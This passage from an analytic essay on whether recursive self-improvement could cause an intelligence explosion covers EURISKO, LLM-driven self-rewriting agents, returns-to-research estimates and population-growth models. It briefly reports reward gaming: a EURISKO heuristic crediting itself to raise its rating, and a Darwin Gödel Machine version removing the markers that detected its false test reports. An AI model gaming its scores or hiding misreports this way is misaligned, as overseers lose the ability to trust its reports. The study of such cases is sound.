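At that factor, the reaction needs more than 1,100 rounds to double. The rounds were also slow on average, because some neutrons emerge seconds after an atom splits. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a declassified Los Alamos document, explains that the early reactors always depended partly on these delayed neutrons, which made the reactors easy to control even when slightly supercritical. A pile becomes uncontrollable when the prompt neutrons, which come out almost instantly, can sustain the reaction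 alone. Fermi knew to avoid that point, which he would have reached by raising the factor another 0.65%.

So a system that crosses *k* = 1 starts to grow, but it may grow slowly. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* similarly objected that in the essay's equation for exponential growth, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, no particular value of *m* separates slow growth from fast. For an explosion, *k* must also end up well above 1, or the rounds must be short.

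### EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules

Yudkowsky's main example of a self-improvement loop that was too weak is EURISKO, which he thought in 2008 might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 1976 because an earlier program of his had stopped producing new results.

The earlier program was AM, short for Automated Mathematician. Lenat gave it 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme examples of any interesting concept. AM varied and combined its concepts to arrive at the natural numbers, arithmetic and the primes. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that it faltered after about 200 discoveries. The share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it started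 defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that his heuristics were less well suited to numbers, which AM had moved on to, than to sets. Adding some new heuristics by hand raised the success rate slightly.

Lenat then decided to have the program find its own heuristics. In EURISKO a heuristic is stored in the same form as any other concept, with labeled entries that the program can read and change. Heuristics can therefore rewrite heuristics, including the ones that do the rewriting. His 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes one case. One heuristic was to generalize any rule that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied it to a successful rule by changing an "and" to an "or" in the test for when the rule might be relevant. The new version passed that test much more often but was no more useful. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the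 mistake. It permanently kept one of them, a ban on replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic, and so became slightly better at improving itself.

EURISKO became famous through a science-fiction war game called Traveller. Players in its national tournament spent a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships, with about fifty design choices for each ship. Lenat, who had never played, entered 146 concepts from the rules. EURISKO then simulated some 10,000 battles between its own designs, and after each one it looked for a general rule that would have favored the winner. One rule it found was that the best choice is nearly always close to an extreme but not quite at it.

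Most players came to the 1981 tournament with about twenty agile ships, each carrying one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the fleet lost fifty ships in four exchanges of fire, while the enemy lost all but one of its twenty. Several opponents resigned early. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Johnson reports that they announced the final version only about a week beforehand. In the first year, a week would not have been long enough for EURISKO to find a good design, but many of its general heuristics still applied, and it won again. The organizers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

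The second victory is better evidence of self-improvement than the first, because rules that EURISKO had found in one year helped it find a new design faster in the next. But each morning Lenat read through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He divided the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and the program, and wrote that neither could have won alone. So even if the loop had kept going, we could not say that EURISKO's own *k* was above 1. Much of what it found was also specific to the game. Under the rules, the first hit on a crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore put 101 people on ships that needed 99, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

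EURISKO did less well elsewhere. In 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including eleven valuable heuristics. None of these was a powerful new rule for set theory or number theory. To estimate *k* from this, we would need to know how many further heuristics those eleven led to. EURISKO could also change its own control code, which selects what to work on next, but every such change caused bugs.

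The program sometimes improved its scores without improving anything else. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat eventually found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. He had to put some of the code where EURISKO could not modify it. Another heuristic was a rule to delete all heuristics written by the machine, on the grounds that they were terrible. The problem was solved when EURISKO deleted that heuristic among the first.

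### Why it ran out of steam

Yudkowsky thinks EURISKO stopped because it lacked "insight", his term for the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most bad options. Its changes were blind, like mutations, or followed simple rules, so they seldom led to enough new improvements. This is probably right as a description, but it is close to restating that *k* was too low. Lenat and others who built such programs offered more specific causes.

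In 1983 Lenat mainly blamed the way he had written the heuristics. AM had done well because mathematical concepts are short in LISP, its programming language, so a small change to the code of one useful concept often produced another. Heuristics were much longer, some with conditions that filled more than a page, and a small change to code that long usually breaks it. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown likewise report that learning new heuristics was much harder than expected, and give representation a crucial role. Lenat's remedy was to split each heuristic into many small parts of known types. As the average length of a part fell from sixty lines to three, EURISKO began to produce useful heuristics again. It also needed a steady supply of new types of part, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

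Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO at MIT, argued in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that discovery halts when new concepts cannot serve as inputs to the process that made them. His main example is the heuristic that took AM from sets to numbers. It worked by recognizing a few simple ways of altering a list, such as adding or reordering elements. The numbers it produced had no structure of that kind, so it could do nothing further with them, and AM used it only once. The move to numbers was the most important step AM ever took, but like the ordinary compiler, it contributed nothing to further steps of the same kind.

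Lenat later came to think that the programs knew too little. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) asked why learning programs don't "just keep on going and become generally intelligent". He answered that we learn at the edge of what we already know, so a program that knows little learns slowly, and EURISKO knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. He had already started Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge by hand until the system could learn the rest mostly by itself. He expected it to reach that point around the end of 1994, and jokingly named September 1 of that year as the day machines would learn. Lenat (1995) described a million hand-written axioms as the "critical mass" that would make further learning possible.

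These causes could all have operated together, since each is a reason for one improvement to lead to few others. But Lenat's last explanation was unusual because it included a threshold set in advance, which his project far exceeded. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) reports that the system grew to about 30 million assertions, after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, without the breakthrough. Lenat may have been right that EURISKO needed more knowledge, since large language models have absorbed vastly more from text and are much better at suggesting useful changes to programs. But he was wrong about how much knowledge was needed, or about hand-written facts being enough.

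For forty years nearly everything known about EURISKO came from Lenat, who published few technical details and later said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, after his death, White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the code had turned up in an archive of old Stanford files. Another programmer has since run EURISKO with almost no changes. Researchers should now be able to find out how far it gets without Lenat removing its bad heuristics every morning, and whether a faster computer would have kept it going.

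### Engelbart's tools for making tools

Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, wanted his team to build computer tools that would make the team better at building tools. Hanson asked why Engelbart had not taken over the world this way. Yudkowsky replied that a computer gave people perhaps a 10% advantage on various problems, only some of which were about computers. The mouse "doesn't run off and write better mice entirely on its own", so *k* was below 1 and people still had to do most of the work. Yudkowsky added that if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, we might have had "a situation on our hands".

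Hanson doubted the 10% figure and asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern tools made so little difference, even to people who build better tools. Yudkowsky answered that he was counting only the gains that go back into making better tools, and that ordinary office work adds nothing to those. He also doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

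However, a 10% advantage does not by itself put *k* below 1, because a tool keeps helping for as long as people use it. Suppose Engelbart's team would have made five more tools as good as the mouse during the mouse's working life, even without using it. Using it makes them 10% faster, so they make half a tool extra, and *k* is 0.5. If they would have made twenty, they make two extra, and *k* is 2. The argument therefore depends on how many equally good improvements remain within reach. Yudkowsky can fairly say that most office workers never build tools, but Engelbart's team spent most of its time building them. Their loop would have been weak only if later tools were harder to invent or less useful than the first.

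### Programs that use language models to rewrite themselves

Since about 2023, researchers have built self-improving programs in which a language model proposes the changes, so the changes are no longer blind in the way that many of EURISKO's were. In 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented one such program, the Darwin Gödel Machine. It starts with a coding agent made up of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent rewrites that program, tests the new version on programming tasks and stores it in an archive. Later rounds can develop any version in the archive further.

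Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. On a second test, covering several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. That version improved less, so some of the gain came from better agents making better improvements. This is direct evidence of a *k* above zero, which nobody had for EURISKO. But the language model stayed the same throughout, so the agent could only get better at using it, and 80 rounds are too few to show where the gains would have ended. EURISKO's scoring problem also recurred. When the researchers tried to train away false reports of test results, one version scored well by removing the markers they used to detect those reports.

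Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, has improved the training of the models it runs on. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve sped up one of the central calculations in training Gemini by 23%, which made the whole training run 1% shorter. The next AlphaEvolve can benefit only to the extent that 1% less training time leads to a better model. The saving is useful to Google, but as a first round of self-improvement it suggests a very small *k*.

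### Can anyone find the threshold before crossing it?

A threshold can explain why any program stopped improving itself. EURISKO stopped, so its *k* must have been below 1, and we can say the same about whatever program stops next. The explanation becomes testable only if somebody can estimate *k* while it is still below 1.

If an outside source feeds neutrons into a subcritical pile at a steady rate, the neutron level settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times what the source would produce alone. That is twice the level at *k* = 0.5, ten times at 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. In AI research, people are the outside source. If *k* rises gradually, research should go twice as fast as people could manage alone, and later ten times as fast, well before machines can carry on without them.

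By this formula, Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 for today's AI would mean that research is going only 11 to 25% faster than it otherwise would. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies a larger effect. If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have reached 1.2 times its old pace, which gives a *k* of about 0.4. The formula ignores the delay before improvements take effect, and both estimates are rough. Still, they make the claim about weak loops testable.

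In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that proponents have no good reason to treat human intelligence as a special point that machines need only pass for runaway improvement to begin. He also distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving one's ability to do it.

*Hard Takeoff* contains an answer to the first point. Yudkowsky expected the real runaway to begin when an AI understands how to do AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. People do that work now, so a machine that does all of it as well as they do could replace them. This gives human level a special role without assuming anything special about the human brain. But the relevant level is then that of a whole research field, not one person, and it could be well above or below human intelligence in other respects. It also doesn't follow that *k* exceeds 1 at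 that level, since human researchers are already at human level and have not set off an explosion by studying AI.

Paul Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. People will use the mediocre version as soon as it is worth the cost, so progress should speed up over years rather than all at once. Yudkowsky's reply to this kind of argument is that weaker versions do come first but don't give much warning. For example, the nuclear pile in Chicago was almost critical only an hour before it went critical. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower than their first successful plane.

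The disagreement is about whether *k* will pass 1 gradually or suddenly. As evidence for a sudden jump, *Hard Takeoff* points to chimpanzees, which have no science even though their brains have much the same overall anatomy as ours. Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion, since evolution had millions of years to make many small changes. Recent experience with programming favors Christiano. Yudkowsky had guessed that people are very bad at writing code because they lack a sense suited to it, and that a machine with such a sense would gain a sudden advantage. Language models instead learned to program in much the same style as people, with the same tools, and were mediocre at it for a long time. In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, conceded that he or Yudkowsky had probably confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, such as whatever separates people from chimpanzees.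 He still expected sudden jumps of some kind.

Christiano also doubts that *k* = 1 is the right threshold to look for, because it applies to machines that have to keep going by themselves, and machines have always worked alongside people. He thinks that people and machines together already have a *k* above 1, and that their progress is accelerating from a slow start. If so, the weakness of EURISKO or the mouse explains very little, and a proponent has to explain why the combined loop has gone so slowly when it has long been strong enough to sustain itself.

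## Diminishing returns: when more intelligence buys less progress

People and machines could have worked together for decades to build better machines and still made only steady progress if each improvement made the next one harder to find. Felten used evidence from computer chess to suggest that machine design might work this way, and he offered this as a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion will ever come.

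### Felten's chess argument

Computer speed and algorithm performance have both grown exponentially since the 1980s, but computer chess ratings have risen only steadily. Felten's second post on the Princeton CITP blog graphs these ratings on the Elo scale, where they follow a remarkably straight line, gaining about 50 points a year. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to take 64% of the points in their games. Whether Elo is the right scale is disputed. Felten saw the same pattern in medicine. Each doubling of computing power helps researchers find drugs and evaluate treatments, yet health improves more like a savings account at 1% interest than like Moore's Law.

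Felten also expected chess programs' ratings to level off soon. Nobody can do better than choose the best move in every position, so there must be a highest possible rating. Suppose that a player makes a mistake on one move in a hundred and that games last fifty moves. The player then gets through about half of the games without a mistake and scores at least 25% even against a perfect opponent, which puts perfect play no more than about 200 Elo points higher. In his next Princeton CITP post, Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put the ceiling at around 3600. Stockfish was then at about 3400, and DeepMind's new AlphaZero was perhaps at 3500, so Felten thought that growth could continue for only a couple of years.

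One reader, an International Master in correspondence chess, doubted that the programs were so close to perfection and proposed testing them on positions with seven pieces or fewer. Tables of perfect play exist for all such positions, so one could let the programs play without the tables and count their mistakes. Ratings kept rising for longer than Felten expected. By 2024 the best versions of Stockfish were rated above 3600 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which volunteers compile from games between programs. Ratings from different lists are not strictly comparable, so this does not prove that Regan's ceiling was too low. Although a ceiling would explain why progress stopped, it would not explain why progress was slow for thirty years beforehand.

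Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. In his model, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its logarithm. If a machine with a score of 10 gains one point a year, it will gain two points a year when its score is 100 and six when its score is a million. It takes about 55 years to go from 10 to 100, and another 340 to reach 1,000. Over a long time *T*, intelligence grows roughly in proportion to *T* log *T*, which Felten called "barely more than linear". He could not prove that machine design works this way, but as someone who had studied computational complexity theory, he found such returns very plausible.

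Proponents have long known this argument. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes a similar one under the name "intelligence fizzle". In that scenario, millions of copies of John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and people still do most skilled work because they are cheaper. Yudkowsky counters that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits in a footnote that this is "incredibly oversimplified".

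Chess is also problematic as evidence about machine design, because the inputs that grew exponentially, fast computers and good algorithms, are themselves products of machine design. The designers' output grew exponentially if we measure it by the speed of their machines, and linearly only if we measure it by how well those machines play chess. Felten's model holds for self-improvement only if the second kind of measure is the relevant one, and the chess graph can't show whether it is. The graph also leaves out the growth in the number of people working on computers. To find out whether returns are too poor for an explosion, we have to compare the progress with the research that went into it.

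### The research equation

Economists usually make this comparison with a single equation. If *A* is the level of a technology and *L* is the research effort that goes into it, then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. The ratio *r* = λ/β is the *returns to research*, which is how many times the technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles.

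In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate why it matters whether *r* is above 1. They imagine a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month on a fixed stock of computers. Two papers make the AI twice as efficient, so after two months the same computers can run two copies. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two copies need three months for the six papers, and four copies need four and a half months for the eighteen, so progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and each later one takes 50% more than the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if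 each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before, which is equivalent to *r* being above 1.

The equation gives the same result. When the technology supplies its own researchers, *L* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β), which equals *A*^(β(*r*−1)). If *r* is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows as *A* rises. If *r* is 1, the growth rate stays constant and *A* grows exponentially. If *r* is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and *A* reaches infinity in a finite time.

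For an example, let β be 1 and let *A* start at 1, with an initial growth rate of 50% a year, compounded continuously. After *t* years, *A* has reached:

| *r* | Formula | 2 years | 5 years | 8 years | 9 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (1 + *t*/10)^5 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 19 | 25 | 32 |
| 1 | *e*^(*t*/2) | 2.7 | 12 | 55 | 90 | 148 |
| 1.2 | 1/(1 − *t*/10)^5 | 3.1 | 32 | 3,125 | 100,000 | infinite |

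If *r* is 0.8, the growth rate falls from 50% to 25% over the ten years. If *r* is 1.2, it reaches 100% after five years and 500% after nine.

An *r* below 1 is a milder failure than a multiplication factor *k* below 1, which makes the loop die out. With *r* below 1, the machines keep working at whatever level they have reached, so the technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly. It can still improve very fast for a while. In one of Forethought's examples, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software gets about thirty times better in a little under a year.

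Felten's model is a much more pessimistic special case. If intelligence *A* grows in proportion to its own logarithm, its growth rate is proportional to log *A* / *A*. Dividing by *A* corresponds to a β of 1. But a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any positive power, so λ is effectively zero, and so is *r*. Felten's model therefore holds only if adding researchers makes almost no difference.

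### Why falling productivity does not settle the matter

The best-known evidence that research is becoming less productive comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues. As Thorstad reports, the paper found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's Law held over that period only because the industry put vastly more labor and money into sustaining it. Thorstad gives similar figures for other fields. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%.

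These findings help explain why computers did not improve faster and faster as they became more useful to engineers. But a fall in research productivity does not mean that *r* is below 1. If chips double every two years, as in Thorstad's version of Moore's Law, they doubled about 21 times in the 43 years from 1971 to 2014. Research grew eighteen-fold, which is a little over four doublings. So the technology doubled about five times for every doubling of research, which puts *r* at about 5. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, and warns that both may be somewhat too high. Both estimates are also higher than they would be if the research input counted only researchers and not spending on equipment.

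Thorstad rightly presents Moore's Law as a prime example of diminishing returns. Yet returns of that size would have been more than enough for an explosion if chips had supplied all of their own researchers and equipment. No explosion happened because the extra research had to come from outside, from companies that hired more engineers and built more expensive factories.

Other fields have much lower returns. For the whole economy from 1930 to 2015, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, which gives an *r* of about 0.3. With those figures, doubling the world's research raises its technology by about 24%. The range from 0.3 to 5 is too wide to infer much about AI from the history of technology in general, so researchers have tried to measure *r* for AI directly.

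### Estimates for AI software

These estimates are about a *software-only explosion*, in which AI improves through better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the rate at which AI software has been improving by the growth in research effort. They usually measure improvement by how much less computation a program needs to get the same result.

Forethought collects several such estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It is 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing programs need, 1.1 for linear programming, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logical puzzles. Chess, Felten's example, is the only one of these fields with a central estimate below 1, at 0.8. The chess estimate compares research with the programs' efficiency rather than their Elo ratings, but on this measure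 too, chess is an unusually favorable example for a skeptic.

Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures by judgment. They first raise them to a best guess of roughly 1 to 4, because developers also improve models after the main training and because new abilities matter more than efficiency. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computers for experiments every year, which would not happen if the stock of chips were fixed. Each upward adjustment could be as large as a factor of two, which is more than the distance between most of the measured values and 1.

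Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, used the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimate is 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision. They acknowledged the method's weaknesses. For example, modern language models depend on residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research, so counting only language papers leaves out some of the work that improved language models. Adding all the vision papers would include many irrelevant ones.

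They also tried a different measure, OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025, which gave an *r* of about 0.96. They calculate that if the supply of computing power stopped growing, all their estimates might have to be divided by three, which would put them all below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, likewise find that an *r* above 1 is not enough if researchers cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

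*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, averages Ho and Whitfill's results over three fields to get a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an *r* of about 1.4. It forecasts that if AI did all the research and nothing else held it up, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the last. With a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

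The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is suspiciously high. It means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, although most economists expect them to get in each other's way. The speed of an explosion depends on β as well as on *r*. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) writes the exponent as β(*r* − 1) and uses the same figures only as an illustration. If we keep the same *r* but set λ to 1, β falls to about 0.72, and the explosion still happens, but the tenfold speedup takes nearly two years.

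Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, addresses a more basic problem. In the usual equation, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one, which implies that a large enough crowd of first-year students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli avoids this by separating two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it does per chip on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Without new capabilities, research has to wait for people to do the tasks AI cannot do, and without greater efficiency, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

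Tadepalli's central estimates are that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The returns for efficiency are therefore just above 1, at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The returns for capability are higher, at 3.45. Tadepalli also drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and 49% of them led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges come from weak and sometimes mismatched data. For instance, the staff figures start in late 2022, while the most relevant efficiency figures cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

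| What researchers measured | Central *r* | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Epoch AI, as Tadepalli reports it |
| Computer vision, from paper counts | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, from paper counts | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software on a fixed stock of chips | none given | 0.5–2 | Forethought |
| Efficiency of AI at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

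Only the estimate for language models has a range that is entirely above 1, and it uses the count of papers that Ho and Whitfill distrust. The other ranges include values both below and above 1, so they are consistent with either a slowdown or an explosion.

One result that Tadepalli includes suggests that the true value of *r* could be far lower. Other researchers retrained old AI systems with and without later inventions, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. But inventions that help mainly in very large training runs contributed a factor of 2,700. The rest made AI only about 2.6 times as efficient in eleven years. Dividing this rate of improvement by the recent growth in staff gives an *r* of about 0.1. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different periods, but it suggests that much of what looks like software progress may depend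 on the growing supply of chips.

The estimates may also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements that developers make after the main training. Chan and colleagues add that more capable AI may help research in ways that no number of extra copies could match. So for now, nobody can use measured returns to rule an explosion in or out.

### Thorstad's criticism and the replies to it

Most of these estimates did not exist when Thorstad published *Against the singularity hypothesis* in 2024. He mainly objects that proponents predict an extraordinary kind of growth with very little evidence. He cites the falling productivity of research, physical limits and bottlenecks. He also argues that machines would not escape diminishing returns by being better researchers. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A better angler catches them sooner but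 then faces the same difficult ones.

Thorstad examines two arguments in detail. One is Chalmers's claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supported it with the example of Turing, whose abilities were not so far above the average person's but who helped to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

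The other argument comes from Bostrom, who holds that intelligence grows at a speed equal to the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further improvements. Bostrom describes several ways recalcitrance might stay low. For example, a machine that had learned from a small database could improve quickly by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that this would help, but sees no reason to think such gains would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence.

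Some of Thorstad's evidence no longer looks as strong. He observed that exponential growth in computing power had brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks, and he invited proponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR has since provided one, which is the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time. Length here means how long a task takes a skilled person. According to Tadepalli, it doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 on. A critic can still answer that the inputs also grew exponentially, and that it is debatable whether human working time is the right scale.

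His point about the pond has also lost some of its force, because everyone who uses the research equation with a positive β already assumes that ideas get harder to find. The outcome depends on whether the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate. Discoveries that help to train more researchers contribute to that growth, while those that only support existing researchers do not.

But his objection to Chalmers applies to the new estimates too. They describe returns over about a decade, while an explosion would need *r* to stay above 1 as AI improved many thousandfold. Both Forethought and Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches its physical limits. Forethought replies that people are probably just the first animals intelligent enough to do science, so there is no good reason to expect the limit to be only slightly above human intelligence.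 That makes an early end to the growth less likely, but *r* could still fall below 1 long before AI reaches the limit.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the recent criticism from philosophers, concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change the abilities of AI quickly enough to affect safety. Most proponents have claimed more than this, but the research equation does make such rapid change at least possible, since a technology with an *r* somewhat below 1 can improve thirtyfold in a year before it slows down.

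### The dilemma for proponents

A proponent might answer Felten that the Singularity has not happened because improvements get harder to find. For this to be the whole explanation, *r* must have been below 1. But then progress would slow down even if machines took over all the research, so this answer also rules out an explosion. Felten and Thorstad can accept that because they do not expect an explosion, but a proponent cannot. If *r* has instead been above 1, as it seems to have been for chips, an explosion remains possible, but diminishing returns do not explain why it has not happened yet.

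One possible answer is that returns have improved. Returns certainly differ between kinds of research. Forethought reports that over several decades almost half of algorithm families hardly became more efficient, while about a quarter doubled their efficiency in less than a year on average. AI research in the days of EURISKO may have belonged to the first group, and the switch to neural networks may have moved it into the second. This explanation is consistent, but nobody has measured *r* for those earlier decades. It also fits badly with Kurzweil's argument that technology has always followed the same accelerating curve.

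The more common answer is that machines will take over the research from people, which can turn steady growth into an explosion even if *r* stays the same. Chan and colleagues think future AI may differ from better chips in this respect, because it could do much more of the research itself.

On this view, diminishing returns still explain why an eighteen-fold increase in chip research only kept progress at a constant pace. But the proponent also has to explain why better technology did not produce enough new researchers to speed progress up.

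## The old loop between ideas and population, and how it broke

For most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported more people. More people had more ideas, which improved technology further, and the loop repeated. Some proponents therefore answer Felten that growth was heading towards a singularity until richer people began to have fewer children, which broke the loop. They expect machines to restore it, since better technology can supply more machine researchers even if it no longer leads to more human ones.

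### Why growth depended on the square of population

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this loop into a simple model. He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention costs no more if more people use it, so twice as many people improve everyone's technology twice as fast. If *A* is the level of technology, *p* the number of people and *g* their average inventiveness, then

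growth rate of *A* = *g* × *p*

Kremer also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows until income falls back to a constant level. As Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, describe this theory, better technology before the industrial era brought only temporary gains in income, and eventually left people more numerous but not much richer. Land is scarce, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Total output is *A* × *p*^α, with α below 1, which makes income per person *A*/*p*^(1−α). For income to stay the same, *p*^(1−α) has to grow as fast as *A*. In percentage terms, population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology:

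growth rate of *p* = *g*/(1−α) × *p*

The number of people added each year is this rate multiplied by the population, so it is proportional to *p*². A population twice as large adds four times as many people a year. Population then follows the curve *p* = *C*/(*D* − *t*), where *t* is time, *C* is a constant and *D* is the date at which population would become infinite. This is called *hyperbolic* growth.

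Kremer's figures roughly fit the model. World population grew by about 0.0003% a year a million years ago, 0.06% at the time of Christ, 0.3% in 1700 and 2% in 1960. Population rose about 24,000-fold over that period, and its growth rate about 6,800-fold. The model predicts that both rise by the same factor, whereas under exponential growth the rate would not have risen at all. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other, and found that those that started with more people grew faster in both technology and population. This is better evidence that more people caused more invention, because a single rising curve cannot show what caused what.

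However, the old loop could speed up growth without high returns to research. Kremer's generous estimate of 1−α, the share of income that goes to land, is one-third. With that share, doubling technology, *A*, lets population rise eightfold before income falls back to its old level. The number of potential inventors then doubles three times for each doubling of technology, so growth speeds up as long as the returns to research, *r*, are above one-third. An AI program that becomes twice as efficient can only run twice as many copies on the same chips, so a software-only explosion needs an *r* above 1. Even if growth did accelerate for thousands of years, that would not show that returns are high enough for a software-only explosion.

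### The forecast of infinite population for November 2026

Kremer was not the first to notice the pattern. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, started from the observation that most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded. People can communicate and cooperate, so the three thought that larger numbers might help them instead. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula, in which *t* is the year:

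*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly Kremer's curve. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. On this curve, each doubling takes roughly half the remaining time, and population becomes infinite in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The paper gave the date as Friday, November 13. The population scientist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that this date was a joke, because November 13 was Heinz von Foerster's birthday.

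The three also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date with the formula and the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The next table compares the formula with Kremer's population figures and, for 2023, with the World Bank figure in Yakovenko (2025), *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*:

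| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.06 |

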